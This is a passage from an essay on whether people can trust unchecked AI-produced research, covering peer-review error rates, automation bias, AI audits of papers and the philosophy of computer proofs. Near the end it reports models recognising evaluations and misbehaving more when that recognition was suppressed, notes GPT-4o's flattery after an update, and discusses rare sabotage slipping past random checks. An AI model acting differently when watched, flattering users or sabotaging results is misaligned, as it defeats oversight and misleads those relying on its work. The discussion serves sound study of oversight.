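Journals normally ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each have an independent 30 percent chance of finding a given error, the chance that they all miss it is $0.7^3$, or about 34 percent. The real figure is probably higher, because an error that one expert overlooks is often hard for the others to find too. But a reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the rest, so the number of errors reported may understate how well some reviewers judged the paper as a whole. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* notes that across several such experiments no reviewer found every error, and some found none.

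*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials of reviewer training, with 616 reviewers, and reports no effect on the quality of their reviews, although the results varied too much to rule one out. Giving people a narrower task looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial each took a short online course, then used a checklist to judge whether one manuscript reported eight important items properly and whether it had switched the trial's main outcome. On average, they got 6.39 of the nine judgements right, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviews and 4.5 expected from random guessing.

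Litvak (2026) has since given AI systems the same kind of test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running the papers through language models and two commercial review tools. GPT-5.5 caught 71, the weakest tool caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, an omission that a careful reviewer would ask about.

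Litvak made the errors harder to find after the models caught nearly all of a first set, so 71 percent doesn't estimate how they would do on ordinary mistakes. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't identify one of Litvak's errors were right. Models are quickly getting better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that early reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors in a test on policy research. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent of the errors in papers that each had one planted error.

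The results can't show how much better the models are than human reviewers, because Litvak tested no human reviewers and errors in medical trials may be harder to spot than errors in psychology papers. But anyone who insists on a human check because people are better at spotting errors in a manuscript needs evidence that they are, and the planted-error experiments don't provide it.

### Automation bias

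People who check a machine's work can also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

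| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

In a more recent experiment with a language model, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with suggestions from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI.

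A person who checks an agent's paper is in much the same position as the people in these two experiments, although neither experiment was about research papers, because the paper provides a number, a conclusion and a reason to believe both. One precaution is to work out the answer before looking at the machine's. Someone checking the spam study could count the lost innocent messages in the filter's output before looking up the figure in the paper. This takes longer than reading the paper and judging whether its figure of 6 is plausible.

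Even people who know exactly what to look for can miss errors. Maxim Topaz, whose team carried out the *Lancet* audit of invented references, missed one in his own article after checking it.

### How many errors do human papers contain?

Authors and reviewers check human-written papers before publication, so the errors in published papers are another measure of how well people check. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, then tried to filter out false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 percent of the papers. Most were minor, but in 24 to 36 percent of the papers, depending on the venue, it flagged at least one that might affect how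 readers interpret or reproduce the work.

Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 316 of the checker's flags and agreed with 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. They also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60 percent of them. If both rates hold for all 2,500 papers, the true average is about $4.66 \times 0.832 / 0.60$, or 6.5 mistakes per paper. The precision estimate may be too high because the people who judged the flags had built the checker and knew what it had proposed in each case, conditions that produce automation bias.

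AI writing tools can't have caused most of these mistakes. Papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, held the year before ChatGPT came out, already averaged 3.8 flags, compared with 5.9 in 2025.

That checker read only the papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare papers with their code. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers sampled, and it reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7 percent incorrect, or 10 percent when they included trivial ones. The agent's reports were therefore usually sound, but these rates don't measure how many problems it missed.

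The most widely reported audit also ran the code. In July 2026 SAI, a research-review company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, used AI agents to reproduce claims from the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Those papers were the top 0.7 percent of almost 24,000 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the agents completed 105 reproductions. They confirmed more than 40 percent of a paper's claims in 34 cases, and more than 80 percent in eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives the same 34 and eight but counts them among the 92 papers with at least five claims to test. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80 percent of its claims confirmed.

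Some of the failures were clearly the authors' responsibility. One paper promoted its method as training only 0.77 percent of a model's weights, but the model its authors released had 6.31 percent trained. In other cases nobody had misreported anything. Four papers depended on models that their owners had since taken offline, so no one can repeat those experiments. 程 points out that failing to reproduce a result is very different from showing that someone faked it.

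The agent can also be wrong. At the same conference, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran an open challenge in which volunteers used coding agents to try to reproduce accepted papers. According to the rules in ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), an automated judge checked the logbooks of these attempts. A summary of the company's report, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, covers 2,226 papers. At least one claim held up in 51 percent of them, and at least one was false or disputed in 23 percent. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. In one case, the organisers withdrew a verdict that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

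Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, counted how often a failed run meant the authors had something to fix. At a smaller conference, their agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, and 85 of the checks failed. According to the audit, the authors had nothing to correct or explain in 68 of those cases. A check can fail because the data are private, for instance, or because a full run takes too long. Three of the 48 successful checks revealed something for the authors to fix or explain. Nobody can work out the share of wrong papers from SAI's results without knowing how often its agents fail on sound work.

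Similar problems occur outside AI research and when humans do the checking. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026), 67 teams of researchers tried to reproduce 64 articles from a leading psychology journal. Starting from the authors' final dataset, 58.2 percent were fully reproducible, compared with 28.4 percent starting from the raw data, because much of the work that turns raw data into a final dataset was hard to reconstruct.

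*Into the Unknown*, where 114 of 135 AI papers failed the integrity gate, had no human papers for comparison, and these audits partly fill that gap. Only 8 percent of the papers in Iversen and colleagues' sample had code that their agent could find for every result it traced. A rule that fails a paper for one untraceable number would therefore fail most human papers too. Human papers would often fail for a different reason, because their authors tend to leave code out, while many of the AI papers contradicted files that were there. But in both groups, the text and the code often describe different methods.

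### Cases in both directions

People have caught many errors in machine-produced work and confirmed many of its results. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* This is human checking at its best, because the problem was famous, there was only one argument to read, and several specialists were willing to set aside other work to read it.

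Specialists had also spent two years reviewing HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Experts evidently confirmed the weakness in far less time than they had spent reviewing HAWK without finding it.

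On the day that Levent Alpöge released his Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found using different AI models. These reports do not yet refute the proof, and some of the problems may be repairable. But each report refers to a particular place in the argument, so Masullo or Conrad can examine it without rereading all 940 pages.

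Mathematicians were right about the classification of finite simple groups, even though they missed errors in its proof. The published proof runs to about 15,000 pages by many mathematicians. In October 2026, Axiom Math's AI agents wrote a formal version, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, as the company explains in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. One likely reason mathematicians were right about the theorem is that they had used it for decades, and a false classification would probably have led to contradictions elsewhere.

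These cases became known because they were striking, so they don't show how often people or machines miss errors. They do suggest that people and machines miss different errors. When an AI system reports a specific fault, a person can often confirm or dismiss it fairly quickly, which seems a better use of an expert's time than looking for every fault unaided.

### Who has time to check?

No one could have nine mathematicians check each proof on a large scale. For the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, that would take 3,348 specialists. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result in the release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Within days, besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI's proofs had needed 14 repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Checking with Lean reduces the work for humans,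 but 58 percent of the results came without a complete Lean proof.

Journal editors in mathematics also receive more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. In AI research, the ICLR conference received 19,619 submissions for 2026, up from 1,013 in 2018, according to Bianchi and colleagues. The computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) puts the number for 2027 at 60,000. In the *BMJ*'s training trial, a review took just under two hours on average. If each of the 60,000 papers got four reviews, as in 2026, and each review took two hours, the reviewers would need 480,000 hours, or about 270 years of full-time work.

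A review of that length can't include running the code. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing an ICML paper at about $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost over $100,000 each. Reproducing 60,000 papers at the median price would cost more than $500 million. GPT-5.5 read and commented on each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents, which would come to $18,000 for all 60,000. At that price, a conference has little reason not to use an AI review as a first reading, provided someone deals with the false alarms. It can't replace reproduction, because the paper alone doesn't show whether the experiments took place.

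Overloaded reviewers may also hand the job to a model without telling anyone, so an editor who asks for a human check may not get one. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the conference's rules on using language models (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

### What the Fields medallists ask for

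In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, signed an open letter that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people added their names within a week. The signatories accept that AI systems can solve major problems and do not complain that AI proofs are wrong, but they object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argue that mathematicians solve problems to understand something, and that a flood of "true/false" statements could get in the way of that. They also write that companies often rush to announce solutions without writing them up properly, isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work.

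They want mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they propose no rule about who should check what. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, is more practical. According to the University of Edinburgh, it sets out what individuals, organisations and governments can do, and calls for commercial work to meet the standards that academics expect of one another.

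Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, gives a practical argument for the signatories' view. People who lack understanding, Cohn writes, cannot work out which questions to ask, so useful answers cannot be separated from the explanations behind them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. He replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human proofs, including the classification of finite simple groups, already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, and that a community can study an AI proof as it studies those.

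Nguyen is right that there are accepted proofs no single reader has ever understood, though for the classification many people each understood a part. Possibly nobody yet understands any part of a new 17-million-line proof. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to study it, but this lack of understanding is not a reason to doubt the proof.

### Someone to answer for the result

Current publication rules require human involvement for a different reason: someone must be responsible for the work. In 2023, arXiv, the website where most mathematicians and AI researchers post their papers, announced that authors must report significant use of AI tools in line with the standards of their field and may not list such a tool as an author. Each author takes full responsibility for the whole paper, however it was produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations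 many medical journals follow, also tells authors to disclose their use of AI and review what it produces. The committee rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

These rules settle who is responsible for an error, but largely leave authors to decide how to look for errors. An author who signs after a quick read is as responsible as one who reran every experiment. Catching errors and having someone answerable for them are therefore separate reasons for a human check. To catch errors, it makes sense to use whatever catches the most, which for many kinds of error is now a program or a model. But even a better AI reviewer couldn't be answerable, because a journal can't bar a model from submitting again or expect it to care about its reputation. The answerable person doesn't have to redo the work, but must know which checks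 were done and be able to stop publication.

Dong and colleagues had an agent run the code and draft complaints. Human reviewers decided which complaints to send to the papers' authors, and later whether the authors had resolved them. Reviewers raised 20 issues about ten papers and eventually closed all of them, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

Making people answerable can also make them check better. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on the aid. For this to work, there must be a realistic chance that someone will ask people to justify what they did. The 398 ICML reviewers were also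 answerable but still broke the rules, perhaps because they didn't expect the conference to find out.

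## Can a good track record justify accepting an unchecked result?

A nurse who takes a patient's temperature doesn't usually check the reading with a second thermometer, because thermometers of that kind have been right for years and the hospital tests its own from time to time. People rely on experts for much the same reason, and on calculators without thinking about it. If an AI system had a long record of correct results, perhaps people could accept its next result too. Reviewers can't examine everything that AI systems now produce, so it matters a lot whether that would be reasonable.

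### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers took up a version of this question in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that reduced the problem to 1,834 cases. A computer took over a month to work through them, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

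Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepts the four-color theorem, which was proved with a computer, relies on the equipment working properly. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, state the premise as "carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims". Pure reasoning can't establish that, so Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem the way they know the result of an experiment. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his remark that "our knowledge must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments". If he was right, a computer proof needs the same kind of support as a thermometer reading, and a track record can supply it.

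Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and carries on. She doesn't test her memory first, and she makes no claim in her paper about how reliable her memory is. Burge held that she is entitled to rely on it unless she has a reason to doubt it, and that her grounds for the theorem are still purely mathematical. Appel and Haken's program did what they would have done themselves, only faster, and they knew what it was doing at every stage, so they could rely on it as they relied on their memories.

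Burge contrasted this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. Others have no such entitlement to believe the genius, but a long enough record of being right would give them an inductive reason to. Duede and Davey put language models in the same position as the genius. They imagine a neural network trained on examples to tell whether four colours are enough for a given case. It has never made a mistake in testing, and it classifies all of Appel and Haken's cases as passing. They think this would justify a strong belief in the theorem but would not amount to knowing it on purely rational grounds.

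How strong the belief should be depends on the network's error rate. If errors are independent, a network that is wrong about one case in 1,000 has only about a 16 percent chance ($0.999^{1834}$) of getting all 1,834 right, as the theorem requires. Duede and Davey propose having the opaque system write out a proof, then checking it with a proof checker that people do understand. They argue that mathematicians can know a theorem this way even if nobody can follow the system or read the proof, which is roughly the position with the Riemann hypothesis.

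The disagreement between Tymoczko and Burge has limited importance for AI research, because both would accept Appel and Haken's result. Burge's entitlement also no longer applies when there is a reason for doubt, and the errors in AI-written papers are such a reason. When nobody can follow a system's reasoning, its record of being right is the only one of these grounds left for accepting its results.

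### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that even an ordinary proof does little by itself to make people believe a theorem. They describe a proof as a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who look for faults. If it holds up, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence grows as the theorem continues to be useful and leads to no contradictions.

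Many proofs have turned out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

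On this account, a theorem has its own track record, separate from its author's, and a new result starts without one, however good its source. De Millo and colleagues were arguing against formal verification, which means proving by long chains of logic that a program meets its specification. They thought nobody would read or reuse such proofs, so the proofs could never build up a record, and people would have to believe them blindly or not at all.

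Two of the three have now applied the argument to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits a single bit, verified or not verified. To accept such a proof, they argue, a mathematician has to trust the model that generated it, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. A mathematician does have to trust the kernel, but not the model, because the kernel checks the model's work. DeMillo and Lipton also blame the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture on shared blind spots in the checkers, but the two bugs were unrelated.

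The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who wrote a *Letter to the Editor* about the 1979 paper, later said it made "some excellent observations" but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. That seems fair, since mathematicians do gain confidence in theorems by using them, but they now use formal proofs too. People building on Lean's library apply its theorems in new proofs every day, so those theorems acquire the kind of track record that De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. Their argument still applies to a 17-million-line proof that nobody has built on. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof is social and argue that formal verification should make collaboration easier.

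### Reliability without transparency

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent the person from ever knowing them. A large weather simulation is essentially opaque because it has too many steps for anyone to follow. In a 2004 passage quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys concluded that computational science must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency", but he left open what should replace it.

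Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, proposed a replacement that they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that tomorrow's will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. In the same way, researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following its steps, provided that the simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek give four sources of evidence for that:

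1. Verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether the results match measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways agree. For example, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak.
3. A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself.

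The track record is only one of the four. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A reliable process must also tend to be right over a suitable range of cases. As a warning, he cites a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to identify criminals from about 1,850 photographs of faces. Durán gives its accuracy as about 95 percent, but argues that nobody would be justified in believing that a person is a criminal because the network classified them as one.

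Simple arithmetic supports him. About 39 percent of the people in the photographs had a conviction or were wanted by the police. If the network correctly classifies 95 percent of this group and 95 percent of everyone else, about 93 percent of the people it flags in that collection belong to this group. In a town where only 1 percent of people do, the figure drops to 16 percent, assuming the network is equally accurate there, which nobody has shown.

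A practical objection to computational reliabilism is that the methods used to establish a process's reliability may themselves be unreliable or opaque. Durán and Formanek require evidence for those methods too, and admit that they can't say where the need for further evidence ends. For research agents, there is less evidence to begin with. Nobody has an exact specification of good research to verify an agent against, agents have a short track record, and agreement between models is weak evidence of robustness because the models learned from much of the same text. So the case for relying on an agent has to come mostly from checking samples of its work.

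### What sixty clean checks establish

Suppose someone draws $n$ of an agent's results at random, checks them thoroughly and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

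| Checks, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 60 checks find no errors, the true error rate may well be zero. But if it were above 4.9 percent, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in 20. A single error among the 60 would raise this upper bound to about 7.7 percent.

These figures assume that the check never misses an error. Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment found about three in ten of the errors planted in manuscripts. If a check catches only 30 percent of wrong results, then after 60 clean checks the rate of errors it can catch could still be as high as 4.9 percent, and the full error rate could be as high as 16 percent.

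A quick, imperfect check on every result is another option. Take 1,000 results, of which 300 are wrong, and a check that passes 95 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 665 | 60 | 725 |
| Rejected | 35 | 240 | 275 |

Of the 725 accepted results, 60 are wrong, or about 8 percent. That is much better than the 30 percent before the check, though the check also rejected 35 good results. But the share of accepted results that are wrong depends heavily on the source's error rate. If 800 of the 1,000 results had been wrong, the same check would have accepted 160 wrong ones and 190 right ones, so 46 percent of the accepted results would be wrong. If only 50 had been wrong, the share would be about 1 percent. Someone who knows how good a check is therefore still needs to know the source's error rate, which they can estimate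 by thoroughly checking a random sample.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check a result if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the result is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check would catch the error, $L$ is the loss from acting on a wrong result, and $c$ is the cost of the check. (If the check also rejects good results, their lost value belongs in $c$.)

Suppose adopting a useless spam filter would cost the email company $5,000, and a check costs $200 and catches 80 percent of errors. If 30 percent of the agent's results are wrong, a check saves $0.3 \times 0.8 \times 5{,}000$, or $1,200, on average, so it is clearly worth making. A check stops paying for itself when $p\,d$, the rate of errors that it can catch, falls below 4 percent. After 74 checks in a row that find no errors, the upper bound on this rate is just under 4 percent, and the company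 could stop checking every result. If a wrong result would cost $1 million, the company would need nearly 15,000 clean checks in a row.

Humphreys raised a related objection to reliabilism. Police might use a face-recognition system that is almost always right, but its one mistake might send an innocent person to prison. He thought that such a grave error could be a reason to stop calling the system reliable, even if it hardly changed the statistics. Durán defends reliabilism against this objection. The cost rule suggests a way to reconcile the two views. The system can be reliable, but a false match does so much harm that a person should still check every match.

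A company that no longer checks every result should still check a few at random. Otherwise it won't notice if the error rate changes.

### When a record carries over to the next result

All these figures describe the results that the sample came from. They apply to the next result only under certain conditions. A thermometer meets most of these conditions automatically.

A good track record can justify accepting an unchecked result only if the new task is similar to the old ones. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39°C, where mercury freezes, and its users can know this in advance. Nobody knows exactly where a learned model stops being reliable, because training doesn't determine its answers to unfamiliar cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was good at finding training methods but no better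 than chance at choosing between research proposals, so its record on the first task would have been a poor guide to the second.

The sample of checked results has to be random. The AI results that people hear about are mostly successes that companies chose to announce, so they are weak evidence about the average result. A sample of whatever is easiest to check can also mislead. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 450 have formal proofs and an error rate of 1 percent, and the other 550 have no formal proofs and an error rate of 20 percent. Someone who checks 60 papers from the first group has a 55 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, although more than 11 percent of all the papers contain an error. Someone who checks 60 papers drawn at random from the whole collection would almost certainly find some errors.

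The bound also assumes that errors are independent of one another. If the 60 results come from six projects, and the results within each project are either all right or all wrong, the effective sample is only six, and the bound rises from 4.9 to 39 percent. Learned models are especially likely to violate this assumption, because every copy of a model has the same weights and may repeat the same mistake. Two of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew in October relied on the same faulty construction. Human researchers also share mistaken beliefs, but one person rarely does all the work in a field.

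A track record covers a particular model with particular instructions and software around it, and developers update their models often, sometimes under the same name. For example, a record of candid advice from GPT-4o would not have predicted the flattery that came with the April 2025 update. Even if a new version is better, sampling has to continue until enough of that version's own results have been checked. If a company needs 300 clean checks and the model changes every two months, the record may be out of date before it is long enough.

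Finally, the system has to behave the same way whether or not anyone will check its work. A thermometer can't detect whether it is being checked, but AI models sometimes can. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a simple human baseline. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when researchers partly suppressed its recognition of tests.

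The best precaution is to choose the sample from real tasks after the work is finished, so the model has no information while it works about which results someone will check. This is enough to detect ordinary errors, but not behaviour that is both rare and serious. If an agent sabotages one result in 1,000, a random sample of 60 has about a 6 percent chance of including a sabotaged one.

### Knowing that a result is true and understanding it

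A track record or a proof checker can give people good reason to believe a result without helping them understand why it holds. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Following Descartes, he doesn't consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself. One of his examples is the claim that a straight line can't cross a circle at more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon becomes convinced that there can't be one, and the attempt also gives them some idea of why, which a Lean certificate would not.

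Friedman is right that most people who accept the certificate are relying on others. But relying on it is different from taking a professor's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check. The blog post *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) makes this point against an astrophysicist who joked that nobody could check the Riemann proof. According to the post, a formal system is meant to separate a statement's validity from people's understanding of it.

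Three results from November 2026 show how far apart the two can be. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed them in order of how well people had "digested" them:

| Result | Lean proof | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up without an external force | Yes | A human-readable proof |
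| The Navier–Stokes equations can do so too | Yes | A paper with a broadly clear strategy, which still needs proper writing |
| The generalised Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Only the Lean code |

The Lean column is the same for every result, so the order reflects how well people understand the results, not how sure they can be that the results are true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the last one that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

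Some philosophers would not call it a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Duede also argued, with another philosopher, that a transparent proof checker can let people know a theorem is true even if nobody can follow its proof. The two positions are compatible if people can know a theorem is true without having a proof that meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

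The fuller sense has practical value for mathematicians. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem before Anthropic's agents formalised it. They think the 13-million-line formalisation probably has little lasting value, because mathematicians want formal proofs they can generalise and connect with other work. Buzzard is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues judge the Navier–Stokes case differently, because the Lean proof settled whether a mostly incomprehensible written argument was correct, which people wanted to know.

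Scientists may also think they understand more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett describe three ways this can happen. Researchers may mistake an AI tool's accurate predictions for an explanation. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. They may also treat the tool as objective, although its data and design reflect particular points of view. Messeri and Crockett reason largely from earlier research on how people think, and did not measure how often scientists who use AI make these errors. In the spam study, a manager who has seen the word-pair filter do best in every test could make the first error by feeling sure that word pairs carry more meaning than single words, when the filter has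 only learned to recognise the company's own newsletter.

Scientists already rely on results they have not followed themselves. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone, so each had to trust the others. But someone understood each part and could answer for it. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts of trust between scientists do not cover opaque AI systems. A partial answer is that people can understand and answer for the test of a result even if they can't follow the system that produced it. For example, researchers can run a sound trial of a drug without knowing how an AI agent came up with it.

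*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) recounts a thought experiment that Tao put to an audience in October. An AI system produces a cancer treatment that passes a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval, but no person understands how the system found it. Tao asked the audience how comfortable they would be with such a drug. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would welcome it. They are right about the patient, and medicine has long used drugs that no one could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. But a trial shows only how well a treatment works in patients like those who took part. A doctor whose patient has a kidney disease that the trial excluded needs either another trial or some idea of why the drug works.
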